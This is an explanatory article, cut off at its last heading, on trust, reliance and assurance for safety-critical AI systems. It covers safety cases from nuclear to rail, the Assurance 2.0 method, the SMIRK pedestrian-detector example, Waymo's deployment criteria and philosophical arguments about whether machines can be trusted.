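# Trust and assurance in safety-critical AI systems

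## What trust, reliance and assurance mean

A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people, or do damage on a comparable scale. Examples include flight controls, pacemakers, railway signals, reactor shutdown systems, and AI systems that steer cars or read medical scans. To decide whether such a system is fit for use, engineers gather evidence about its design and behaviour and use it to justify a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated purpose. They call this established practice assurance. Outside engineering, people more often ask whether they can trust the system. Writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes problems because trust is an attitude towards a system rather than a process for evaluating it.

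In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2017) calls systems "critical" if they have significant potential to cause harm. He points out that avoiding this harm is seldom a system's main purpose. A customer orders a banking system to do banking, and adds security as a further requirement. Safety requirements therefore tend to state what a system must not do, such as overdose a patient or leave the runway, and customers easily leave them unsaid. Regulators require more severe failures to be less frequent. On an airliner, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen even once in the service life of all aircraft of that type. US guidance gives a rough figure of one in a billion per flight hour.

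### A hospital adopts a diagnostic tool

AI tools already help Britain's National Health Service (NHS) spot strokes and skin cancers, according to a government press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Suppose a hospital buys a tool that flags likely strokes on brain scans, so that a radiologist can read those scans first.

The radiologist on the night shift trusts the tool if she willingly depends on its flags, knowing that a mistake would hurt a patient. She relies on it if she acts on the assumption that it works, whatever she feels about it. With forty scans waiting, she may rely on the tool without trusting it, starting with the flagged scans because the hospital has told her to, while privately thinking the tool is poor. Philosophers widely accept that trust involves reliance "plus some extra factor" (Hawley, quoted in *Honesty and Its Limits*,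 2026), but they disagree about what the factor is and whether a machine can supply it.

Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the tool that justify depending on it, above all that it finds strokes in this hospital's scans of its own patients. The tool would have these properties even if every doctor ignored it. Assurance is the work of giving the people who must decide about the tool justified confidence that it has those properties. A system can easily be trustworthy without anyone being able to know it. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, David Tate (2021) compares machine learning with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would carry.

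Hospitals rely on a lot of software without assurance. Under two NHS standards, the manufacturer should document a safety argument (DCB0129), and the hospital should document its own (DCB0160) because the risks depend on how and where staff use the product. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. Among the installed tools for which they obtained assurance data, about 17% had both documents and about 70% had neither. These figures cover all kinds of digital tools, not only AI. A missing document does not make a tool dangerous, and some of these products are presumably excellent, but clinicians use them every day without a written argument that doing so is safe.

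According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" both standards, although changes in the law allow future versions to be fully binding. Oskrochi and colleagues less exactly call both standards legal requirements. The review gives AI as one of its reasons for reopening the standards, which do not adequately address the risks of AI systems.

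### Three conditions for a trustworthy system

A good score on test scans is not enough to make the stroke tool trustworthy. Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. Used correctly, it dependably does its job well.
2. Used correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable.
3. The people who are meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

The phrase "used correctly" limits the first two conditions to the operating domain, the engineers' term for the place, users and circumstances for which the makers designed the system and claim it is safe. A stroke tool built for adult scans may be useless on children's scans, but that doesn't make it less trustworthy for adults.

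The last condition is unusual because it makes trustworthiness depend on people as well as on the machine. Tate's first example is a self-driving car that leaves its driver idle for hours and then needs her to take decisive action at once. People are very bad at monitoring a task they take no part in, so he holds that such a car cannot be trustworthy, however well it drives the rest of the time. His other example is software that helps physicians read medical images in breast cancer screening. It had improved cancer detection in controlled experiments, but he cites a 2015 study by Lehman and colleagues which found that in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection, and that in some cases patients did worse. One explanation he reports is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

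The same could happen with the stroke tool. It might pass every test the manufacturer runs and still do harm on the night shift if the radiologist starts skimming the scans it has not flagged. How much she trusts the tool therefore affects whether it is trustworthy in Tate's sense. Her trust needs to be calibrated, meaning that it matches the tool's actual performance. The manufacturer cannot establish the third condition alone because it does not run the ward, which is a good reason to ask the hospital for its own safety case.

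### Whose confidence, and for what decision

Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. How much confidence is enough depends on who is deciding and what they stand to lose or gain.

The developer decides whether to release the tool, and for what uses. It needs to know that the tool works and, as Tate notes, that it will make money and that the liability is bearable. The hospital decides whether the tool is worth its price and safe on its own wards. The regulator decides whether to permit the tool, and checks that it complies with laws and standards. The regulator may well tolerate less risk of injury than the developer does.

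The operator, here the radiologist, must by contrast decide whether to rely on the tool for each scan, dozens of times a night. A general statement that the tool is safe gives her little help with any one scan, so she needs a sense of when it is likely to be wrong. Test results, training, the design of the screen and familiarity with the tool all contribute to that sense.

A patient being scanned usually has no say over the AI tool and may not know it exists, but the affected public gradually decides whether to accept such tools in its hospitals. Two sources describe wishes that accuracy figures would not meet. In their foreword to the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published by the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, the commission's chairs write that trust "must be earned" and report that people want clear accountability and want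 someone to hear their concerns and act on them. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, adds that patients want to know when AI is in use and that it supports clinicians without replacing them.

Evidence that persuades one party may not persuade another. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate remarks that this was irrelevant to regulators, though the public might well take it into account.

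### The assurance case and where it came from

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. For the stroke tool, the claim might be that it is acceptably safe for ranking adult head scans at this hospital, provided that a radiologist reads every scan. The evidence would include test results and training records. The argument would include reasons why the test scans resemble the hospital's own, and why the radiologist can still catch a stroke that the tool fails to flag.

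The evidence supports the claim more or less strongly but doesn't prove it. The strength of that support is called confidence, and it is different from reliability. A trial on 200 scans and a trial on 20,000 might both suggest that the tool catches 95% of strokes. The claimed reliability is the same, but the larger trial justifies far more confidence in it.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, introduced licensing and with it the duty to produce a safety case (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, a review of six UK industries). The early cases were narratives about a plant's design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain considered adopting an American reactor type that used computers for more of its functions, including emergency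 shutdown. According to Rushby, the engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals.

In 1972, a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. North Sea oil platforms nevertheless stayed under an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases, and by February 1992 the government was consulting on regulations to require them, according to Barrell (1992), then head of the regulator's offshore division. Cullen wanted a safety case mainly to assure the company running the platform, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. According to Rushby, reportable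 offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade, but Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence, in any industry, that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them.

Rail followed in 1994, as the government privatised the network, and defence in 1996, when a revised procurement standard made safety cases essential. By the late 1990s, Bishop and Bloomfield listed military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* as fields that explicitly required safety cases. The documents varied in quality. In a 1995 passage that Rushby quotes, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid complained that they invariably had to annotate industrial safety cases to extract the argument. Such complaints led engineers to set out the argument as a hierarchy of claims, often in a diagram. The broader name "assurance case" came into use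 when they later applied the same structure to security and other properties.

### Certification by checklist

The older way to certify a system is to follow a standard that lists the evidence the applicant must produce. This is still the normal way to certify software on airliners. The guidelines for airborne software, DO-178C, contain 71 objectives. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet all of them, and people independent of the developers must do the checking for 33. Software whose failure would be minor must meet only 26.

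The guidelines omit the argument. For instance, one objective in DO-178C is that the software's high-level requirements be verifiable, but the document gives no reason for it. Rushby's reconstruction is that the objective gives reviewers more confidence in their other checks, because a requirement too vague to test is also hard to compare with what the aircraft needs. The committee that wrote the guidelines presumably had a similar reason in mind. DO-178C accepts alternative methods if the applicant can supply a rationale for them, and it names an assurance case as one way to present that rationale. Applicants find it hard to supply one because they have no official rationale to compare it with.

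The checklist has an excellent record. According to Rushby, as of 2017 investigators had traced no aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, although they had implicated flawed requirements in some. He worries that nobody has a good explanation of why the guidelines work. This matters little while new aircraft resemble old ones, but once the software becomes more autonomous or its makers build it by new methods, nobody can say which of the 71 objectives are still effective. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, the protocol for a study of an AI tool, likens a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, and by that comparison a completed checklist presents the results without discussing them.

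An assurance case sets out the reasons for its claims so that developers, assessors, regulators and the public can examine how credible those claims are, according to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), an article on safety terminology. Yet Sujan and colleagues report that companies usually keep this kind of document confidential, and that in the petrochemical industry it often runs to several hundred pages. A regulator with enough staff can work through one. The radiologist cannot do so at three in the morning, and her patient has probably never heard of it. This raises the question of whether an assurance case can take the place of trust, and for which of these parties.

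## The view that evidence should take the place of trust

Many assurance engineers argue that an assurance case can and should replace trust for anyone who has to approve a system. Tate makes the argument most bluntly. He wrote his 2021 paper to criticize the way executives and policy analysts were urging developers to "build in" trust when designing AI systems. A technology chief at General Electric, for instance, had written that none of the promised benefits matter "unless you have built-in trust".

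Tate replies that developers cannot build in any important kind of trust. A watchmaker can build accuracy into a watch because accuracy is a property of the watch, but trust is an attitude of the people who use a system or live with it. Developers influence that attitude but cannot determine it at the design stage, because it also depends on training, familiarity and events outside their control. To get operators to rely on a system to the right degree, developers have to test designs and ways of working with them, often by trial and error. Tate knows of no design method that produces the right attitude in advance.

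Tate also thinks that the word "trust" hides differences in what people need. A 2020 report on military AI by Michèle Flournoy and colleagues said that the Pentagon's testing should aim to build trust with commanders and operators. As he reads it, a commander needs assurance that the system is fit to deploy, an operator needs to know when to rely on it, and Congress wants a reason to pay for it.

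He sees the same fault in calls for "transparency." A regulator and an operator need different facts, put together in different ways, but the metaphor suggests that everyone looking through a clean window would see the same thing.

Tate would therefore have developers replace general talk of trust with a specification that states, for each party, the claim that party needs, the argument and evidence for it, and the level of confidence required. A state regulator might need high confidence that a self-driving car yields to pedestrians at night, while an insurer might accept lower confidence in a claim about yearly injury costs. The purpose of testing is then to produce the evidence that these arguments still lack.

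This matters commercially because Tate expected that the use of some systems would soon be limited mainly by developers' inability to show how trustworthy they were. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, still attributes slow adoption partly to uncertainty about testing and assurance, alongside problems with acquisition and requirements. Tate accepts that for customers and the general public, the psychology of trust matters as much as actual trustworthiness. His proposal is strongest for authorities that can demand and examine evidence.

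### Claims, steps and side-claims

Tate does not explain how to build a good assurance case. The most demanding current method is Assurance 2.0, which Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the fact that no feasible amount of testing can by itself establish the failure rates that regulators require of airliners. Engineers also need prior reasons to believe that the system contains few or no critical faults, and the assurance case sets out those reasons.

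The case is a tree in which subclaims support the top claim and rest in turn on evidence, and a written justification accompanies every step. Older methods let authors argue in whatever way they liked, but Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step:

- **Concretion** replaces a vague claim with a precise one. "The brakes are good" might become a claim about stopping distance on a dry road.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as a claim about a program with a claim about its specification.
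- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, for example one subclaim for each hazard or component.
- **Calculation** works out a value in a claim from values in its subclaims, such as a stopping distance from a speed and a reaction time.
- **Evidence incorporation** attaches a test result, observation or analysis to a claim at the bottom of the tree.

Subclaims alone are seldom enough to establish a claim. If engineers show that they have controlled each of nine hazards, the system could still be unsafe because of a tenth, or because two of the nine occur together. The step from the nine subclaims to the claim that the system is safe therefore needs a side-claim, which is an extra claim that the step is legitimate. Here, the side-claim would be that the engineers have found all the hazards and considered them in combination. The supporting evidence might be that competent people diligently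 carried out a recognised method of hazard analysis.

Bloomfield and Rushby require each step to be deductive. If the side-claim and all the subclaims are true, the parent claim must be true as well:

(side-claim and subclaim 1 and subclaim 2 and …) → parent claim

Many people who write about everyday argument would find the requirement for deductive steps too strict, since most ordinary reasoning only makes its conclusion likely. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that a non-deductive step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim, and the safety flaw may lie in that missing subclaim. The top claim remains uncertain because the premises are only plausible, but deduction forces developers to write down every premise so that others can question it.

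The conclusion must also be indefeasible, a term from the theory of knowledge. Developers meet this standard when they have dealt with every credible objection thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. Small doubts may remain if the developers have identified them. The standard gives everyone a stopping point, which a general demand for "more evidence" does not. Because people are fallible and cannot be sure they have met it, Bloomfield and Rushby have them examine the case from several sides and deliberately search for objections.

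A case this explicit could easily become too long to read. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) propose keeping specialist knowledge in separate "theories" that the case cites. They borrow an example from a tutorial by Michael Holloway, in which a father wants an assurance case before he lets his son's friend Tim drive the boy to a game. The case rests on four claims: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for careful driving, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. These seem reasonable, but the father cannot tell whether they are the right four. Bloomfield and Rushby would have experts write a theory of safe driving by young men, drawing on accident data. The case would cite this theory, with side-claims that it is credible and that it applies to Tim. Other fathers could reuse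 the theory. This makes the case shorter and probably better, though the father now depends on experts whose work he may be unable to check.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence enters an Assurance 2.0 case in two steps. The developers first use it to support a claim about "something measured", which states only what they observed. They then argue from this to a claim about "something useful". For example, testers might measure that their tests reached a certain standard of code coverage. They would then need a theory of testing to support the useful claim that the program contains no unreachable code.

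A case from the Second World War shows the danger of skipping a step. The US Army Air Force asked statisticians in New York where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the air force had measured only planes that came back, so the accurate conclusion was that a plane could survive heavier damage to its fuselage than to its engine. Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, because planes with badly damaged engines had not returned.

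Even when the argument from measurement to use is sound, the evidence may be weak. The probability of a claim given the evidence can be a misleading measure of the evidence's strength, because people may have believed the claim already. If engineers are 95% sure that a system works, and it then passes a test that any system would pass, they will still be 95% sure, but the test will have contributed nothing to their confidence.

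Confirmation measures are formulas for that contribution. One, due to John Maynard Keynes, takes the logarithm of the claim's probability after the evidence divided by its probability before. An expert who moves from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a score of 0.26 in base 10, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". Another, published by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim in 1952, compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

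score = (P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) / (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

The score runs from −1 to 1, and irrelevant evidence scores 0. Suppose the claim is that a pedestrian detector works on unfamiliar streets, and one that does would pass either of two tests with probability 0.9. The first test uses the same streets as the training images, so a detector that has merely memorised those streets might pass with probability 0.6. A pass then scores (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.2. The second test uses new streets, which the memorising detector might pass with probability only 0.05, so a pass scores (0.9 − 0.05) / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.89. An engineer who began at even odds should be 60% confident in the claim after a pass on the first test, and about 95% confident after a pass on the second.

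The same reasoning explains why engineers want different kinds of evidence. Evidence raises confidence in a claim most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose engineers are 70% confident in a claim after a first round of successful tests, and expect a second, similar round to succeed with probability 0.98 overall and 0.99 if the claim is true. Success would raise their confidence by a factor of 0.99 / 0.98, to about 71%. Suppose instead that they analyse the code without running it, and expect a clean result with probability 0.70 overall and 0.95 if the claim is true. A clean result would raise their confidence to 95%.

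Evidence can strongly confirm a compound claim without supporting one of its parts. Learning that a playing card is an ace, for example, raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, but the probability that it is red remains one half. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require separate support for each part.

These probabilities are human estimates, and a developer who wants a high score can choose estimates that produce one. Bloomfield and Rushby accept rough answers on a verbal scale, or even informal use of the ideas without numbers. The more important benefit may be that assessors have to imagine how the evidence would look if the claim were false. Whether engineers can combine such estimates into one figure for a whole case is a separate, disputed question.

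### Looking for reasons to doubt

People who build a case naturally look for support for it. To counter this, Assurance 2.0 lets anyone attach a defeater, a recorded reason for doubt, to any part of the tree. A defeater can start as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", and somebody must then investigate it and make it specific.

Until that happens, the challenged claim and the claims above it that depend on it count as unsupported rather than false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a simpler convention in which a defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. The intermediate "unsupported" status seems more useful during development, when most doubts are still open.

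If the doubt proves mistaken, the developers refute it with an argument and evidence, and keep a record of the exchange so that later reviewers need not repeat it. If it proves correct, they change the argument or the system. They may also accept a correct doubt as residual if its likelihood, combined with its worst consequences, is small enough. They have to keep track of the total, since ten minor doubts about a program might be tolerable but a hundred would not be.

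A long list of defeaters does not prove that the search for them was thorough, because developers can pad the list with trivial variations. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards, and say that a hazard analysis should be judged by the record of the method and the care with which the team applied it, not by how many hazards it lists.

### A pedestrian detector, from top claim to evidence

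Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of an emergency braking system called SMIRK, which runs only in a driving simulator. When the simulated radar finds an object on a collision course, SMIRK passes the camera image to a neural network that decides whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, the car brakes. The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 separate items of documentation. The branch of the case that deals with missed pedestrians would look roughly like this in Assurance 2.0:

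| Step | Resulting claim | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | SMIRK brakes safely for pedestrians | |
| Concretion | In its operating domain, SMIRK brakes if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian | This is the right meaning of "safely" |
| Decomposition | SMIRK does not miss pedestrians, and does not brake for anything else | There are no other relevant hazards |
| Substitution | The network recognises any pedestrian whom the car would hit within four seconds | Four seconds is long enough, and the radar and brakes work |
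| Concretion | The network misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | Misses in single images seldom add up to a missed person |
| Evidence incorporation | The network missed at most 7% of such pedestrians in the test images | The test images represent the operating domain |

The operating domain is deliberately easy. It consists of rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. The pedestrian must be upright, so the claim does not cover a person lying in the road.

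For the decomposition, the team held a hazard workshop with people from all the organisations involved and found two hazards. The first is failing to detect a pedestrian, who may then die, though the driver still has a chance to brake. The second is needless emergency braking, which can also kill and which the driver can do almost nothing about.

A calculation supports the four-second limit. At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for a dry road, it stops in about 27 metres. Borg and colleagues also checked the limit by calculating braking distances at different speeds.

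A 7% miss rate is less alarming than it sounds because the camera takes ten images a second. If misses were independent, the network would miss the same person in five successive images about once in 600,000 times. But images a tenth of a second apart look nearly alike, so the misses aren't independent. The team therefore added a requirement that, in 99% of runs of five images, the network miss a pedestrian in no more than one.

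The underlying evidence is a test on images that the developers never used, run by engineers from a company that took no part in training the network. The training images contain three simulated people: a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual. The final test images show a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. A network that had memorised the training figures would probably fail on these images, so a pass is more informative.

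The detection score still does not fully measure whether the system would brake correctly. A detection counts as correct only if the network's box overlaps enough with the person's true outline. In one image, the network drew too large a box around a real pedestrian, which counted as a false alarm even though braking would have been right. The team therefore also planned tests of the whole braking system. The test settings, such as the pedestrian's position, speed and direction, allow 2,430 combinations, from which the team chose 25 that together include every pair of settings.

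Now suppose a reviewer attaches a defeater to the other branch, the claim that SMIRK does not brake for anything but pedestrians: *the network may mistake an unfamiliar object, such as a traffic cone, for a person*. The doubt is reasonable because the network was trained mostly on pictures of people. SMIRK's design addresses it with a second network, which compresses each image and tries to rebuild it. This network rebuilds images badly when they differ from the training images, so if the error is too large, SMIRK rejects the object and does not brake. To test this, the team designed 13 scenarios in which spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids cross the road. Success in these scenarios would be evidence against the defeater.

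The answer raises new doubts. The second network was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than ten metres away. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it. This prevents it from later mistaking a rejected cone for a pedestrian, but it also means that a real person rejected by mistake will never trigger the brakes. A careful developer would record this risk as a defeater to the claim about missed pedestrians.

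None of this would justify using SMIRK on a real road, and Borg and colleagues say that nobody should. They found that simulated images were especially limited as examples of things that are not pedestrians. A safety case for a real car would also have to show that findings from simulated roads apply to real ones, and each expansion of the operating domain would require revisiting parts of the tree.

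### Who has to understand the case

Borg and colleagues report that even this minimal domain produced a large safety case. Developers of bigger systems will be tempted to generate theirs with software, and Bloomfield and colleagues have built a tool that assembles cases from reusable theories. But in *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) now worries that automation could produce coherent documents that nobody really understands. An expert may believe she follows a fluent argument until someone asks her to explain it.

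Bloomfield argues that safety cases in the British nuclear industry were always meant to show that people understood the risks well enough to take responsibility for them. He would therefore have each decision-maker write a statement of what they understand, why it is enough for the decision, and what doubts remain. Reviewers might also be given plausible but faulty output from a tool to see whether they notice, or be asked to defend a case without the tool's help. He describes this work as preliminary, and it has not yet been tested in trials. On his account, evidence justifies a decision only if the people making the decision understand the evidence. This answers a common caricature of assurance engineers, that they would replace trust with paperwork.

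### Waymo's safety case

Waymo, which carries passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, uses a safety case whose top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, take the definition from car industry standards. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Evidence can help establish how large a risk is, but somebody still has to judge how much risk society should accept.

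Waymo divides hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by poorly placed sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as getting too close to a cyclist. The remaining hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car. For each group, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, with targets that its evidence must meet.

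Waymo distinguishes its safety case from its safety framework, the set of methods and rules it uses to approve new software, vehicles and service areas. The safety case is the argument that these methods, if staff apply them consistently, will keep risk at an acceptable level. It therefore covers the repeated approval procedure as well as any one version of the car, which suits a product whose software keeps changing.

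*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) published the twelve criteria that reviewers use before each deployment. Waymo's blog post about the paper, *Safe to Deploy*, says that no driverless-car company had previously shared so much detail about its safety processes.

| Criterion | What Waymo's reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the causes of hazards and verified the measures against them |
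| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement, and the risk from any failures |
| Collision avoidance testing | How it handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of good driving |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
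| Impeded progress | How often it stops, slows down or gets stranded when it should not |
| Rules of the road | How well it obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Its behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Its performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and whether new ones keep turning up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with each software bug according to the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
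| Risk management | Whether staff are resolving, on time, any risk that remains above "very low" |
| Field safety | Whether staff monitor cars on the road and can restrict or suspend the service |

Some of these criteria concern how the car performs, and others concern whether staff have done their work properly. A good predicted crash rate cannot make up for an unexamined backlog of bugs, because one of those bugs might make the prediction wrong.

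Reviewers consider the results for all the criteria together and reach a qualitative judgement, because Favarò and colleagues know of no current way to combine risks from such different sources into a single figure. Favarò and colleagues report that one serious event can still block a release, and that this has happened.

Waymo's decision to release software passes through three levels. Each method has an expert who recommends targets and reports the results. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a safety board makes the final decision. The company sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit a disappointing result. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as barring driving in dense fog, introducing the software gradually or capping the fleet's mileage, so that a fault the reviewers missed would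 do less harm. Waymo then checks its predictions against crash data from the road.

Waymo also uses the idea of defeaters, though less formally than Assurance 2.0. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the staff who run the methods it examines, partly so that it will find gaps in their reasoning, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias. The argument is looser than Bloomfield and Rushby would like, because meeting the twelve criteria does not entail that the risk is reasonable. Favarò and colleagues say the criteria are not sufficient by themselves.

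Waymo's safety board can question the experts and see their data, so for the board this process comes close to what Tate recommends. People outside the company have less information. The 2025 paper leaves out the numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. A city official can learn from the paper that Waymo compares its predicted collision rate with that of human drivers, but not how much better the prediction must be before the board approves a release. Unless she or an outside auditor she relies on can see the targets and results, she has to trust that Waymo's standards are high and that it meets them.

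## The dispute over whether a machine can be trusted at all

Tate wants developers to say less about trust because the word is vague. Some philosophers make a more basic objection, that trust is the wrong attitude to take towards any machine. Even if they are right that nobody can properly trust the hospital's stroke tool, it takes a further premise to conclude that assurance engineers need only provide evidence that it works. Other philosophers reject the objection itself.

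### Betrayal and disappointment

The dispute draws on a distinction between trust and reliance from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), an article about relations between people. Baier points out that people often keep relying on others they no longer trust. For example, after someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They might rely on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner, and on the shopkeeper to take precautions to protect his profits. If they also believe he would not want them harmed, they trust him as well.

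For Baier, trusting people means relying on their good will towards you. As a first approximation, she defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Relying on people's habits, fears or self-interest is something less than trust, and the difference shows when they let you down. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had never depended on his good will.

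Trusting someone in this sense also means giving them some discretion. Parents let a babysitter decide how to look after a child, within limits that most people understand without instructions. A babysitter who repaints the nursery has overstepped those limits, even if she meant well. This part of the account applies fairly easily to machines. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an expert panel agreed to define such trust as giving a system discretionary power over a specific task. The panel also held that anyone who gives a system this power becomes vulnerable to betrayal, but it is much less clear how a machine could betray anyone.

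Baier treats trust as compatible with evidence. She says that reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the other person's good will, or at least no good grounds to expect ill will or indifference. But those grounds concern the person's attitude, which a failure rate does not measure.

### Three accounts of trust, tested on AI

The philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, asks whether AI could be trusted under any of three leading accounts of trust. He was responding to a European Commission expert group, whose 2019 guidelines called for trustworthiness in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. All three accounts hold that a person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes it competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it fails, but they disagree about what else trust requires.

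| | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can failure be a betrayal? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Why must the trusted party act? | The motive does not matter | From good will towards the person who trusts | From a commitment to the relationship |
| Does AI qualify, according to Ryan? | Yes, but this is only reliance | No, because it feels nothing | No, because nobody can hold it responsible |

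On the rational account, trust is a prediction based on weighing the pros and cons. A passenger can make such a prediction about a driverless car, so AI can be trusted in this sense. Ryan argues that the rational account does not describe trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, so the rational account implies that they can also trust him. Ryan thinks this is plainly wrong.

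He adds Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should reach the same judgement about how reliable someone is, but nobody expects them all to trust the same people. People sometimes extend trust despite a bad record, as when they make peace with an enemy who has broken earlier agreements.

On the affective account, which develops Baier's idea of good will, the trusted person has to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Engineers can program a system to produce a caring response, but on Ryan's view the outcome does not matter to the system, so it cannot be moved in this way.

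The normative account of trust concerns what people ought to do. Those who accept someone's trust must understand what they are being trusted to do, be free to break that trust for a good moral reason, and be fit to be blamed if they break it for a bad one. For example, a friend who promised to keep a secret should still call the police if the secret is that a kidnapped politician is being held in the basement. Ryan contrasts this with a robot chauffeur imagined by Herman Tavani, which refuses to run a red light when Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. Tavani feels let down but concedes that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the software left the robot no alternative.

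If trust requires good will or answerability, and machines have neither, then machines cannot be trusted. The employer example gives the first premise some support by showing that people often mean more by trust than a successful prediction, but it does not show that they always do. Good will also cannot be all that trust adds to prediction. In Richard Holton's well-known counterexample, a confidence trickster relies on his victims' good will without trusting them. On the second premise, Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative. People now use far more general systems, and his argument covers them only if they too feel nothing and cannot answer for what they do.

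### Whether "trustworthy AI" shifts the blame

Ryan also argues that calling a machine trustworthy treats it as something that could bear responsibility, which lets its makers and users avoid theirs. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody has enough control over it. Ryan replies that companies already have to answer for products that behave in ways they did not intend. If a fault in a car's decision-making causes a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to blame the car's autonomy.

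Ryan applies the same reasoning to large systems that combine people and software. Someone who buys at auction on eBay relies on the website and its algorithms, but trusts the company to deal fairly with fraud. He would therefore replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and ask whether the organisations are trustworthy.

His account of who is responsible is convincing, but his claim about the word "trustworthy" is a prediction about behaviour, and he offers no evidence that firms which advertise trustworthy AI escape more blame than others. "Reliable" is open to the same abuse, since a company could say that its car was reliable and the crash was bad luck. In any case, the law decides who pays on grounds other than the word a company uses. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) warn that if engineers stretch "reliability" to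 cover ethical requirements, people may come to regard responsibility as a design problem with a technical solution.

### Reliance with penalties attached

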